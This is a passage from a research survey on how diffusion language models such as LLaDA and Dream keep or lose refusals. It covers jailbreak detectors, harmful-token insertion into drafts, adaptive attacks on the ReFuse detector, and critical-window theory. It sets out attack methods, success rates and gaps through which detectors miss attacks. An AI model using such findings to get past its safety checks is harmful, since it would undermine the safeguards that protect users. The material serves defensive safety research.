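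In the paper's first set of results, the step-0 ratio scored 0.86 on LLaDA and 0.90 on Dream for plain harmful requests. When an attack had altered the starting draft, it scored between 0.15 and 0.49 across the models. The combined results are as follows, with two numbers where there were two attacks:

| Model and condition | Step-0 ratio | Full-vocabulary slope | Refusal slope | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
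| LLaDA, plain harmful request | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| LLaDA, altered starting draft | 0.45, 0.17 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| LLaDA, predictions replaced at step 8 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Dream, plain harmful request | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Dream, altered starting draft | 0.39, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.92 | 0.98, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Dream, predictions replaced at step 8 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

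The combination never scores below 0.83, but on plain harmful requests it does worse than the step-0 ratio alone.

The table also lists scores of 0.94 and 0.96 for the step-0 ratio on plain harmful requests, where the first results had 0.86 and 0.90. Bach and colleagues describe the data the same way for both sets of results and don't explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error with this many requests is about 0.01, and a deterministic measurement on the same requests should give the same number twice. Other scores in the paper differ for known reasons. A comparison of word lists gives 0.896 for LLaDA but used only about 50 requests of each kind, and a score of 0.777 comes from responses of 256 tokens instead of 128. The unexplained difference presumably arose because one of the two sets used different requests or settings from those described. It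 doesn't change the broad pattern, but it makes small differences between signals hard to trust.

A detector with a good ranking score can still miss many harmful requests once its thresholds are set. When Bach and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 10% of harmless requests, the detector caught 78% of plain harmful requests on LLaDA, but only 26% and 20%, respectively, of the two attacks on the starting draft. On Dream, the corresponding rates were 82%, 91% and 70%. Detection of plain harmful requests on LLaDA fell to 32% when responses were lengthened to 512 tokens.

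These scores measure how well the signals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A signal can score well and still predict harmful endings poorly. The step-0 ratio is high when the model gives refusal tokens a lot of probability and is therefore likely to refuse. On a fourth model, LLaDA-MoE, the ratio scored 0.95 for plain harmful requests, but the model refused 99% of them, so nearly all the ones the ratio detected were going to end safely anyway.

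This also undermines the argument that the three signals together catch every successful attack. Bach and colleagues reason that such an attack must either start with a low safety gap, which the step-0 ratio should reveal, or change the predictions quickly later on, which the slopes should reveal. But the step-0 part of their rule flags a *high* ratio, so it misses drafts that start with a negative gap, which have a low ratio. The scores of 0.11 to 0.17 in the hardest cases show the same problem, because they mean the attacked drafts looked less like refusals than the drafts for harmless requests did.

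Bach and colleagues varied the strength and timing of known attacks. One weakened attack on LLaDA evaded the signals, but it produced only fragments with no usable harmful content. They did not test an attacker who optimizes against the detector, and they say this experiment would strengthen their work the most.

### The cost of crossing

The argument for the slopes rests on Bach and colleagues' theorem that crossing from safe to harmful takes a minimum of kinetic energy, meaning change in the network's predictions. For a fall in the summed gap from +δ to −δ in time T, that minimum is

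4δ² / (T · M · G²),

where M is the largest number of masked positions during the crossing, and G measures how sensitive the gap is to small changes in the predictions. The proof assumes that positions are independent, that the gap changes smoothly, and that the masking schedule never moves faster than a set rate.

The proof also treats the set of masked positions as fixed, although the sampler in these experiments fills one position at every step. Suppose three masked positions have gaps of +3, −1 and −1, for a total of +1. If the sampler fills the first and the predictions at the other two don't change, the total drops to −2, and the draft has crossed zero without using any kinetic energy. In practice, filling a position usually changes the other predictions, but the theorem is supposed to hold in every case.

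Another problem is that a single position can make G very large. At a position with refusal mass R and compliance mass C, the definition gives G² = 1/R + 1/C, and the theorem uses the largest G across all positions and steps. With masses of 0.30 and 0.03, G² is about 37. If the compliance mass at one position is 0.0003 instead, G² rises to over 3,300 and the minimum energy falls by a factor of about 90. Bach and colleagues argue that an attacker who exploits a large G has to work where both masses are substantial, but the formula makes G large only where at least one mass is small.

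Very small refusal masses are realistic. On LLaDA, Wang and colleagues count a refusal signal as active once the average refusal mass over the first 16 positions exceeds 0.00589. At that mass, 1/R alone is about 170, so the guaranteed minimum may be too low to matter in practice.

Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem holds in only one direction, since a model can also change its predictions quickly while writing a difficult but safe answer. The slopes did detect several attacks, and that result doesn't depend on the theorem. But the theorem can't provide a guarantee about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

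### A safety distance that shrinks

He et al. define *safety distance* as 1 minus the probability that the text at a given step is safe. To estimate it, they drew samples from the model at each step and counted those that contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They tested LLaDA-1.5 on 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, with an attack on the prompt, and found that the average distance fell as generation went on.

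They explain the fall by assuming that every step shrinks the distance by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, an attack that raises the distance to 0.5 with 20 steps to go would leave a distance of 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06, at the end. Multiplying the factors together gives the formal result that enough remaining steps make the distance as small as one likes, provided that the factors don't approach one.

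If the distance is the chance of a harmful ending, the assumption that it shrinks by a fixed factor at every step is hard to accept. The martingale property keeps the average of that chance constant in undisturbed runs, and a constant can shrink by a fixed factor only if it is zero. The assumption would then hold only for a model that never produces harm. It also fails after a disturbance, because the average is constant from that point on.

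If each sample had been a full completion by the same sampler, the share with a listed phrase would have stayed the same on average, but the measured curves fell. So the samples were more likely the network's immediate predictions for all the remaining masks, which become more coherent as the draft fills up.

A small example shows how this can produce a falling curve. Suppose a model writes one word per step and always refuses, half the time with "I apologize" and half the time with "My apologies", both of which are on the list. If the tester samples both words at once from their separate predictions, half of the samples come out as "I apologies" or "My apologize" and match nothing on the list, so the distance is 0.5. Once the model has written the first word, the second is certain and the distance drops to zero, even though the chance of a harmful ending was zero from the start.

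The phrase list also introduces errors. For one kind of adversarial prompt on LLaDA, 66% of final answers were unsafe according to the list, but a GPT-4o judge found only 18% harmful. At least 48% of all the answers were therefore classed as unsafe by the list but not considered harmful by the judge. A fall in the distance could mean that answers became safer, or just that harmless answers became more likely to include an apology.

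He and colleagues also estimated the shrinkage factors by dividing each distance by the one before it, then multiplied them together. The intermediate distances cancel, so the product is just the last distance divided by the first. A product well below one shows that the distance fell overall, as the curve already showed, but does not show whether it shrank at each step. On LLaDA-1.5, the product stayed close to one when the prompt placed the request inside a structured context, although the distance fell under one such attack on LLaDA and Dream.

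A better test of shrinkage would be to disturb drafts at different steps, finish each one many times, and check whether drafts with more steps left end safely more often. The drafts would all have to contain the same amount of harmful text.

### Signals inside the network

A single reading of a word list also can't distinguish a brief lean towards refusal from a settled one. Wang and colleagues therefore measure persistence, the longest unbroken run of steps in which the refusal signal stays active before the sampler writes a token. Generations that ended in unsafe answers also gave some probability to refusal tokens, but it was weaker and less stable. So a harmful answer doesn't necessarily mean the model never leaned towards refusal.

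In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) derive a signal from the network's hidden activations, so it doesn't depend on particular words. It tracks activations related to refusal at every generation step, in both left-to-right and diffusion models. In some harmful generations they found what they call incomplete internal recovery, in which the activations move back towards refusal but not far enough, and the text shows no sign of it. They also used the signal to build a jailbreak detector, which worked on attacks that were not in its training data and added less than a hundredth of the computation that existing defences need.

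One might expect incomplete recovery near the edge of a basin, where a draft is pulled somewhat towards safety but ends up on the other side. It would also occur without a basin if h moved up and down at random, because some of the runs that end in harm would still have risen towards safety along the way. To tell these apart, a tester would have to finish the drafts from the high point of the recovery and check whether they had a better chance of ending safely than drafts from the same prompts without a recovery.

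Some information is available even before the model has written anything. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained two simple classifiers on the activations at this stage, one for the prompt's positions and one for the masked response positions, using 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests. Their detector, ReFuse, takes a weighted average of the two scores and returns a fixed refusal if the result is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model generates its response as usual.

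The two classifiers catch different attacks. On LLaDA, one attack designed for masked models succeeded 63% of the time with the prompt classifier, but only 6% of the time with the response classifier. Another attack, which rewrites the prompt, succeeded 2% of the time with the prompt classifier and 30% with the response classifier. Across nine sets of harmful prompts, ReFuse cut the average attack success rate from 63% to 3% on LLaDA, and from 44% to 13% on Dream. It also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 12% to 16% on LLaDA and from 28% to 33% on Dream.

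Unlike Bach and colleagues, Hazimeh and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the detector. This attacker saw the detector's score after each attempt and rewrote the prompt accordingly. After nine rounds, the attacker succeeded on 11% of the harmful goals. Hazimeh and colleagues did not test an attacker with access to the classifiers' gradients, which would show directly how to change a prompt to lower the score.

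ReFuse looks strong as a defence, but we can learn little about basins from it. Its classifiers were trained to recognise harmful *requests*, which a model may well refuse anyway. Without any defence, Dream complied with none of the plain harmful requests in the test and LLaDA with 14%, yet a perfect classifier of this kind would flag them all. ReFuse also scores each prompt before the first token, so every run on a prompt gets the same score, whatever happens to the draft afterwards.

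*ForeSight* (2026) comes closer to measuring h, although it deals with left-to-right models. For each prompt, the model writes a complete response, and a separate judge labels that response as harmful or not. A predictor then learns to predict this label from the model's activations after a single token. Because the label depends on the complete response, a harmful request that the model refuses counts as safe.

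For a diffusion model, a tester could train a predictor to estimate what share of the completions from each draft are safe. The tester should then check the predictor on different drafts for the same prompt. A predictor that only recognizes dangerous requests can score well on a mix of prompts, but it can't tell a draft with 90% safe completions from one with 40% when both answer the same request.

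## Disturbing a draft and counting how often it returns to safety

The return rate is the share of disturbed drafts that still end safely. It measures how strongly the safe set attracts drafts by the effect on the final answer.

### Running the test

The test requires harmful requests that the model reliably refuses, because a model that usually complies has no safe behaviour to return to. If 20 undisturbed runs on a request all end safely, the chance of a safe ending on that request is probably above 86%. MMaDA, one of the masked models that Yamabe and Sakuma tested, gave harmful answers to 80% of requests without any disturbance and to 90% after one harmful token entered the draft. That rise is almost no evidence about whether a safe basin exists.

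For each request, the tester runs the sampler to step k, saves the draft, replaces d of its tokens with harmful text and lets the sampler continue. Varying d gives a curve of return rate against size of disturbance, while varying k shows how much the remaining steps matter. The curve should include d = 0, which gives the baseline and exposes any fault in saving and reloading drafts. Masking the d tokens instead of replacing them is another useful control. If masking lowers the return rate just as much, the drop comes from losing part of the refusal, and the harmful text adds nothing to it.

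With 400 independent trials and a return rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. But suppose the tester runs 20 trials on each of 20 requests, and the drafts for any given request either always recover or never do. Repeating a request then adds no information about other requests, and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 points. It is therefore better to estimate an average over requests by running a few trials on each of many requests. Plotting a curve for a single request still requires many trials on that request.

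The measured return rate also depends on the judge. Yamabe and Sakuma scored the same outputs with GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful; with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content as harmful or not; and with a list of refusal phrases. With 32 harmful tokens in the draft, LLaDA's return rate was 3% according to GPT-4o, 8% according to Llama Guard and 27% according to the phrase list. The list includes words such as "illegal", "crime" and "However", which a harmful answer can easily contain. With no disturbance, the list counted 95% of answers as safe, against 98% for GPT-4o. Together, the list's errors made the curve look flatter than it was.

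Frozen tokens cause another problem because they stay in the final answer, where the judge reads them along with the model's own text. A tester can check whether they affect its score by having the judge score an otherwise harmless text that contains the same tokens.

### Random and harmful disturbances

*Basin stability*, a standard measure in physics, is the share of random disturbances from which a system returns to its attractor. Menck and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *How Basin Stability Complements the Linear-Stability Paradigm* as a way to measure the size of the basin. The usual stability analysis tests whether very small disturbances die away, which does not show how large a disturbance the system can take. To estimate basin stability, one draws disturbances from a chosen distribution, runs the system after each, and counts the returns. The standard error depends only on the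 return rate and the number of trials, so the method works even when a system has far too many possible states to map.

In the four-unit Hopfield network, five of the sixteen states always lead to the stored pattern, six do so half of the time, and five never do. If every state is equally likely, basin stability is (5 + 3) / 16, or 50%. The return rate is 100% after one flipped unit, 50% after two, and zero after three or four. Plotting the return rate against the number of flipped units gives more information than basin stability alone, which depends on how often the tester draws large disturbances.

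For text, the return rate also depends on the kind of disturbance. If 100 of DiffusionGemma's 262,000 possible tokens would push an answer towards compliance, ten tokens drawn at random would include one of them only about 0.4% of the time. Random disturbances could therefore easily miss the direction in which a basin is narrow.

However, words that have nothing to do with harm can also weaken a refusal. Yamabe and Sakuma placed single words in the middle of a fully masked response to one harmful request, and measured the probability that LLaDA gave to a set of refusal phrases. Some unrelated words lowered this probability, but words naming the harm did not lower it consistently. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that this is because words naming the harm often appear in refusals, while unrelated nouns rarely do. The experiment covered only one request and did not measure the final answer, but it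 is a good reason to compare at least three kinds of disturbance: random tokens, fluent text from an answer to a harmless request, and fluent harmful text. If the harmless text weakens refusals as much as the harmful text, the model is probably just continuing an answer that seems to be under way.

### Harmful text in LLaDA's drafts

Yamabe and Sakuma measured how unmodified models respond when harmful text enters the draft at different steps. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, each with a harmful answer written by another model, and repeated the test three times. Each response had 128 positions and the sampler took 128 steps, so a draft at step 4 normally holds about four written tokens. In the disturbed draft, these tokens all came from the harmful answer and every other position was a mask. LLaDA then filled the masks but could not change the harmful tokens.

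The table shows LLaDA's results according to GPT-4o, with the return rate converted to the log-odds of a safe ending. The last column is a comparison curve in which each harmful token lowers the log-odds by a constant 0.5.

| Step, and number of harmful tokens | Harmful answers | Return rate | Log-odds of a safe ending | Fall in log-odds per added token | Return rate if each token had the same effect |
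|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% | 3.9 | – | 98% |
| 1 | 17% | 83% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 97% |
| 4 | 44% | 56% | 0.2 | 0.44 | 87% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% | −0.8 | 0.26 | 48% |
| 16 | 89% | 11% | −2.1 | 0.16 | 2% |
| 32 | 97% | 3% | −3.4 | 0.08 | 0% |

If a barrier surrounds the safe basin, drafts should usually return to safety after small disturbances, and the return rate should fall sharply once the disturbances are large enough. The log-odds would stay close to 3.9 for the first few tokens and then fall steeply. The comparison curve has no barrier, since every token counts equally, but its percentages also stay high at first and then drop. A sharp fall in the percentages is therefore weak evidence for a barrier, and the log-odds are a better guide.

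LLaDA's averages show neither pattern. The first harmful token has by far the largest effect, dividing the odds of a safe ending by about ten. After that, each doubling of the number of harmful tokens divides the odds by roughly two to four. The one-token result is somewhat uncertain, and Yamabe and Sakuma give it as 17% harmful in one place and 21% in another, but both figures are many times the baseline. The other two judges also recorded a jump in harmful outputs at the first token, from 1% to 15% with Llama Guard and from 5% to 19% with the phrase list. LLaDA-1.5 behaved almost identically, with return rates of 99%, 85%, 65%, 38%, 13% and 3%.

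Four harmful tokens also reduced the probability of a refusal phrase to close to zero, but 56% of the answers still ended safely when the drafts were finished. Someone relying on that probability alone would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost nearly all its tendency towards safety.

These results count against a wide safe basin at the start of generation, but they leave the later steps largely untested. The number of harmful tokens rises with the step, so the last row combines a larger disturbance with less time to recover. The disturbed drafts also contained no refusal text. By step 32, an undisturbed draft might hold 32 refusal tokens, and these would influence everything the model writes next. To see whether they create a basin, a tester would have to keep most of them and replace only one, four or eight. If a draft with 28 refusal tokens and four harmful ones returned to safety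 much more often than 56% of the time, the refusal text would be providing some protection.

Freezing limits what the last row can show as well. With a quarter of the response fixed as harmful text, Yamabe and Sakuma consider a safe answer that fits its context practically impossible. The 3% return rate may reflect that constraint more than any preference of the model's. (Training on disturbed drafts can raise the return rates considerably.)

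Yamabe and Sakuma also varied the length of the response from 32 to 512 tokens, which made little difference to unmodified LLaDA. They suspect that the model was so vulnerable that a few harmful tokens were enough at any length, in which case the result doesn't show that the number of harmful tokens matters more than their share of the response. At 512 tokens, the attack success rate rose even without a disturbance, so a tester needs a separate baseline for each length.

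### A threshold that averaging could hide

The smooth curve is an average over 100 requests. It could fall smoothly from the first token even if every request had a barrier, meaning a number of harmful tokens at which the model switches from always recovering to never recovering. The curve would then show only how these thresholds are spread across requests. In that case, LLaDA's results would mean that 2% of requests fail without any disturbance, 15% fail at the first harmful token, 27% at the second to fourth, 25% at the fifth to eighth, 20% at the ninth to sixteenth, and 8% at the seventeenth to thirty-second. The remaining 3% would withstand all 32.

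The published figures count against the strictest version of this explanation. If the request and the number of tokens fully determined the outcome, all three runs would have given the same share of harmful answers. But the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points with either one or four harmful tokens. If every request had the same chance of failing, the expected values would be 3.8 and 5.0, respectively. With eight tokens, the standard deviation was only 0.6 against an expected 4.6, so three runs are too few to settle how much of the outcome depends on the request. The threshold may also depend on which tokens enter the draft, which the sampler chose at random. A word like "the" presumably does less damage than one that typically begins an answer.

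Yamabe and Sakuma ran the same test on 50 requests from AdvBench, which tend to be more direct and easier to refuse. One harmful token raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 2% to only 8%, but four tokens raised it to 54%. For LLaDA-1.5, the figures were 2%, 6% and 46%. A small rise followed by a much larger one is closer to what a small barrier would produce. But LLaDA's rise from 2% to 8% is a change from one request to four, so the effect of a single token on this set could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

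Curves for individual requests would show whether the requests have sharp thresholds or all have the same chance of failing. Suppose the test with four harmful tokens is run 20 times on each request. If every request had a 44% chance of failing, most would fail between 5 and 13 times. With sharp thresholds, most would fail either every time or never, though the average would still be 44%. Using the same inserted tokens for all 20 runs, then repeating the whole set with other tokens, would also reveal thresholds that depend on the tokens. One set of curves for 100 requests and the six conditions in the table takes 12,000 runs.

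These tests would not work with deterministic decoding. As the tester added harmful tokens one by one, the outcome could only switch between safe and harmful, so every curve would look sharp whether or not there was a barrier.

### Adding noise to a finished answer

In a *forward-backward experiment*, the experimenter disturbs a finished sample by adding a chosen level of noise, then lets the model remove it. For a masked model, the noise level is the share of masked tokens. The method shows which features of the sample survive each level of noise.

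Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and regenerated them with a diffusion model that received no information about the image's class. A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes. At about half of the full noising time, the class suddenly changed. Some details still survived beyond that point, so a leopard could become a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears. The researchers measured these changes by feeding 10,000 original images and their regenerated versions to an image classifier. The classifier's outputs for each pair became abruptly less similar at the transition, while the activations of its early layers, which respond to local details, changed gradually.

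That is how a basin would behave, with the class "leopard" surviving noise up to some level and then changing. If refusal is a similar high-level feature of a text, it might follow the same pattern. But text has no class labels to check, so in a follow-up study, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) tested whether words change together. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles, masked a fraction of each, and had a masked language model fill the gaps. They repeated this 50 times at every masking level.

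For each token, let σ be +1 if it changed and −1 if it came back the same. The correlation C_ij between positions i and j is the average of σ_iσ_j minus the product of the two averages. The *susceptibility* is

χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii,

which is roughly the number of tokens that change together. If all tokens change independently, χ is 1. If they change in blocks of five, with each block changing completely or not at all, χ is 5.

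At low masking levels, only isolated words changed. The susceptibility peaked at about 60% masking, where changes were correlated over seven or eight tokens, and then declined. Sclocchi and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase transition because they found the same peak in artificial tree-structured data, at the noise level where the top of the tree became unrecoverable. In artificial data with correlations but no hierarchy, the correlated regions kept growing up to full noise.

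The text result is far from showing that the meaning of a whole answer flips at 60% masking. Seven or eight tokens make only a phrase, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer differ throughout. Neither study included refusals.

Masking part of each finished refusal and counting how many come back as safe answers would reveal very little about a model that nearly always refuses. The return rate would be high simply because harmful answers are rare, even without a basin of attraction. Suppose that 2 of every 100 undisturbed answers are harmful. If an ideal masked model masks and refills its own answers, the overall shares of safe and harmful answers stay the same, so as many answers must change from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. At most 2 can change from harmful to safe, so at most 2 of the 98 safe answers can turn harmful, whatever the masking level.

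Requests that the model refuses about half of the time would be more informative. The return rate for refusals would fall from 100% with nothing masked to about 50% with everything masked, because the model then starts afresh. The masking level at which the rate drops would show how much of a refusal must remain for the model to restore the rest.

The experiment can also start from harmful answers, and Yamabe and Sakuma ran a test very close to this. When they left 32 of a harmful answer's 128 tokens unmasked, a noise level of 75%, LLaDA turned 97% of the drafts back into harmful answers. With four tokens left, a noise level of 97%, it did so 44% of the time. LLaDA refuses the same requests 98% of the time when it starts from nothing. Both noise levels are well above the 60% at which the correlation between word changes peaked in the Wikipedia passages. The set of harmful answers is therefore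 the best candidate for a wide basin in these experiments. However, a different model wrote the harmful text, so LLaDA might not reach such drafts on its own.

### Letting the sampler revise the disturbance

In all of LLaDA's results, the sampler froze the harmful tokens. The low return rates could mean that the network tends to continue harmful text once it is there, or only that the sampler prevents the network from removing it. A sampler that can revise tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

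*Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReMDM, a sampler for masked models. At every step, ReMDM masks each written token again with a small probability, and it fills masks faster to stay on schedule. Suppose 50 of 100 positions have tokens and the schedule calls for 60 after the next step. The ordinary sampler fills ten masks. With a remasking probability of 10%, ReMDM masks about five of the 50 written tokens again and fills about 15 of the 50 masks, which also leaves 60 tokens. The model doesn't need retraining because it still receives drafts with the usual proportion of masks.

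Remasking can fix errors that arise when the sampler fills several positions at once. If a sentence could begin "They sell" or "She sells", choosing the two words independently can produce "She sell". Remasking one of the words lets the network choose a form that fits the other. In tests without any safety component, more sampling steps brought ReMDM's text close to the quality of a left-to-right model of the same design.

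If the sampler remasks each token with a probability of 10% at each step, a harmful token has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 steps without being masked. Once it is masked, though, the network predicts that position from the rest of the draft, and if the rest is harmful, the same word may well come back. Wang and colleagues argue that a good token will probably replace a bad one because of the abundant context around it. This works when most of the context is good, but by the same reasoning, remasking a mostly harmful draft would remove the last traces of a refusal.

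One could run LLaDA on the same disturbed drafts with and without remasking, using the same number of steps. If remasking raised the return rate considerably, freezing would explain much of the damage. An unchanged rate would mean that the network's predictions were keeping the draft harmful. One version of ReMDM is particularly suitable for this kind of test. It writes most of the response, then repeatedly masks and refills tokens while keeping the proportion of masks constant, and finally fills the remaining masks. The update rule stays the same throughout the middle phase, so the tester could disturb the draft there and see whether the return rate rises with the number of repetitions, which comes close to the textbook question about attractors.

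Another version remasks tokens more often if the network gave them a low probability when it wrote them. An inserted token has no such probability, so the tester has to choose one. A higher value would make the harmful text more likely to survive. The effect is limited, since the least certain token is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be remasked as the most certain one, but a report of the results should still include the value.

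LLaDA2.1 replaces a written token only when another candidate passes a confidence threshold. A random token in a fluent sentence should be easy to replace, because the surrounding words make a different token much more likely. A harmful token surrounded by other harmful tokens may already be the most likely one in its position, in which case no alternative would reach the threshold. This model's return rate after random disturbances could therefore be very high and still be weak evidence of how often it recovers from harmful ones.

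DiffusionGemma revises the most freely. An inserted token affects the network's next predictions, and after that it survives only if the network predicts it again. This makes the test very similar to flipping a unit in a Hopfield network, except that three other parts of the sampler can affect the result. First, the summary of previous predictions still reflects the undisturbed draft, and the tester can keep it, blank it as at the first step, or recompute it from the disturbed draft. Second, the temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps, so a late disturbance is followed by less random sampling than an early one. Third, the sampler may stop as soon as its predictions are confident and stable, which would cut short a slow recovery. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a comparison of step counts with early stopping switched off and the temperature fixed at 1,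 and the same settings would suit a disturbance test.

DiffusionGemma can't revise a finished canvas (a block of 256 tokens), so disturbances to finished canvases belong in a separate test. The model may not recover even when it can still revise the disturbed text. In a small test from July 2026, text that it was free to overwrite still steered some of its answers towards harm.

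## Finding the step at which the outcome is fixed

A run starts with some chance of a safe ending and finishes with an answer that is either safe or harmful, so the outcome must settle in between. It may settle gradually or within a few steps, a short span that researchers call a *critical window*. Li and Chen (2024) introduced the term in *Critical windows* for image generators, in which the class of an image or the colour of its background often emerges within a narrow part of the process. If safety also has a critical window, a harmful token could do much more damage before it than after, and a monitor would need to check the right steps.

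### Branching from each step

To find the window in a particular run, the tester takes the draft at each step, finishes it many times, as when estimating h, and calculates the share of continuations that end the same way as the original run. The window is where this share jumps to nearly 100%.

If a model refuses a request 98% of the time, the share starts at 98% in a safe run and has almost no room to rise. In a harmful run it starts at 2%, so the jump is easy to see. But collecting 50 harmful runs would take about 2,500 attempts, so it may be easier to use requests that the model refuses about half the time.

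If the run has a single jump, the tester can find it by binary search, checking the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. A 128-step run takes seven checks. At 100 continuations per check, that is 700 continuations, compared with 12,800 for branching from every step.

Another method uses many runs but only two continuations from each draft, and measures how often the two agree. If p is the chance of a safe ending at the start, and Var(h) is the variance of the safe-ending probability across runs at the current step, the chance of agreement is

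p² + (1 − p)² + 2 Var(h).

The average of h stays at p throughout, so only the variance changes. Agreement starts at 50% when p is 50%, but at 96% when p is 98%. Agreement must therefore be well above its starting value, not just high, to indicate that the outcome is fixed.

Neither method works with a deterministic sampler. Li and Chen instead add noise to a finished output and regenerate it, as in the forward-backward experiments on photographs and Wikipedia passages. The added noise differs each time, so the results can vary even with a deterministic sampler. Because the noise can also change a feature by itself, Li and Chen expect their test to place the window at a lower noise level, and therefore later in generation, than branching would.

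### One theory for diffusion and left-to-right models

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) explains critical windows in left-to-right and masked models with one argument. It treats a generator as the reverse of a process that destroys information. This process cuts tokens off the end of the text for a left-to-right model and masks tokens at random for a masked model. A feature of the text is fixed at a given step if the damaged text at that step still reveals it.

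Their main theorem compares groups of outputs by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Take refusals as a small group within the larger group of safe answers. Suppose the damage is heavy enough that damaged refusals and damaged safe answers are at most ε apart, but light enough that damaged safe answers and damaged harmful ones are at least 1 − ε² apart. If the model then regenerates text from damaged refusals, the results are no further from the distribution of all safe answers than

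ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the probability of a harmful answer divided by that of a safe one. At this level of damage, the model has settled on a safe answer but not on which kind.

If 98% of answers are safe, the bound is about 1.7ε. Applying the theorem to the harmful answers instead means inverting W, which becomes 49, and the bound rises to about 36ε. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare outcomes, which matter most in a fairly safe model. A suitable level of damage may also not exist, and then the theorem gives no information.

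For a masked model, Li, Karan and Chen analyze a case with only two possible texts, which differ at d positions. When a share t of the positions is masked, the chance that at least one of the differing tokens is visible is 1 − t^d. We can define the window as opening when this chance is 10% and closing when it is 99%. In a response of 128 tokens, the window then closes after about 11 tokens are revealed if the texts differ at 50 positions, and after about 77 if they differ at only five. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ almost everywhere, so their window should come early. A harmless answer and a harmful one that differ only in a few details could stay undecided much longer. The calculation assumes that tokens appear in random order, but LLaDA's sampler usually keeps the most confident predictions first, so the actual window could come earlier or later.

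### Jailbreaks and training on corrections

The same theory gives a simple model of jailbreaks. A left-to-right model has a safe mode, which always opens with a refusal, and a harmful mode, which almost never does. The first few tokens reveal the mode, so they are the critical window, and an attacker who controls them decides the outcome.

Li, Karan and Chen argue that this explains why it helps to train on corrections, answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Such training makes a harmful opening possible in the safe mode too, so the opening no longer fixes the outcome. Their condition covers only whether the safe mode can produce such an opening, but how often it does so also matters. Suppose that 98% of answers are safe, and that half of the harmful answers start with a certain compliant phrase. If 0.1% of the safe answers also start with it, an answer with this opening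 has a 9% chance of ending safely. If training raises the 0.1% to 10%, the chance becomes 91%.

Li, Karan and Chen tested the theory on left-to-right models by cutting off answers at different points and regenerating the rest. They first had Llama 3.1 8B complete five sentences by choosing one of two words for each. The probability of getting the same choices again jumped exactly at the tokens where each choice became clear. They then used 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, with 100 regenerations per cutting point, and counted a window wherever the probability of the same final answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring points. On the MATH benchmark, windows appeared in 42% of answers from Llama, 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen2.5, so most answers had no sudden jump by this measure. Answers with windows were correct less often, by as much as 73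 percentage points for Llama on one science benchmark. The steps that lead to a refusal may behave differently from steps in a calculation.

### Speciation

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) study the point during generation at which an image's class becomes fixed, for example as a panda rather than a seashore. They call this *speciation*, by analogy with evolution. In their model, time t is zero for clean data and increases as noise is added, so generation runs from large t to small. The noising process multiplies the data by e^(−t) and adds noise whose variance soon approaches 1.

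Let Λ be the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most, which Biroli and colleagues assume is the direction that separates the classes. At time t, the difference between classes contributes a variance of Λe^(−2t). Speciation happens when this equals the variance of the noise:

Λe^(−2t_S) = 1, so t_S = ½ log Λ.

Before speciation, noise hides the class. Afterwards, the classes are distinct, and a run rarely switches between them. The theory also gives a potential for the draft's position along the direction that separates the classes. This potential has one valley early in generation and two valleys with a high barrier between them after speciation, so commitment in this model involves basins.

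Biroli and colleagues trained generators on pairs of classes from five image datasets and measured how often two continuations of the same draft ended in the same class. Agreement rose from 50% to 100% on every dataset. The predicted speciation times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05, but the five agreement curves looked very similar when the researchers divided time by each dataset's predicted speciation time.

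Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, extended the criterion to discrete data. Each of their data points is a list of N entries that are either +1 or −1, with an average of m in one class and −m in the other. At every step, noise flips each entry with probability β/2. For small β, the speciation time is

t_S = log Λ / (2β), with Λ ≈ 4Nη(1 − η)m²,

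where η is the share of data in the first class. With N = 10,000, m = 0.8 and β = 0.0001, speciation is about 43,800 steps from the clean data if the classes are equally common, and about 38,700 if the split is 90 to 10. The lopsided mixture therefore commits about 5,100 steps later in generation.

At the predicted time, two continuations agreed 77% of the time with equal classes and 96.7% of the time with a 90:10 split. The second figure is more relevant to a model that usually refuses. With a 90:10 split, agreement is already 82% at the first step, so a tester who took 77% agreement as the sign of commitment would conclude that the outcome was fixed from the start. Simulations and an experiment with black-and-white handwritten digits supported the theory. However, the theory covers random flips, not masking, which hides tokens without replacing them with wrong ones.

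### How a second valley appears

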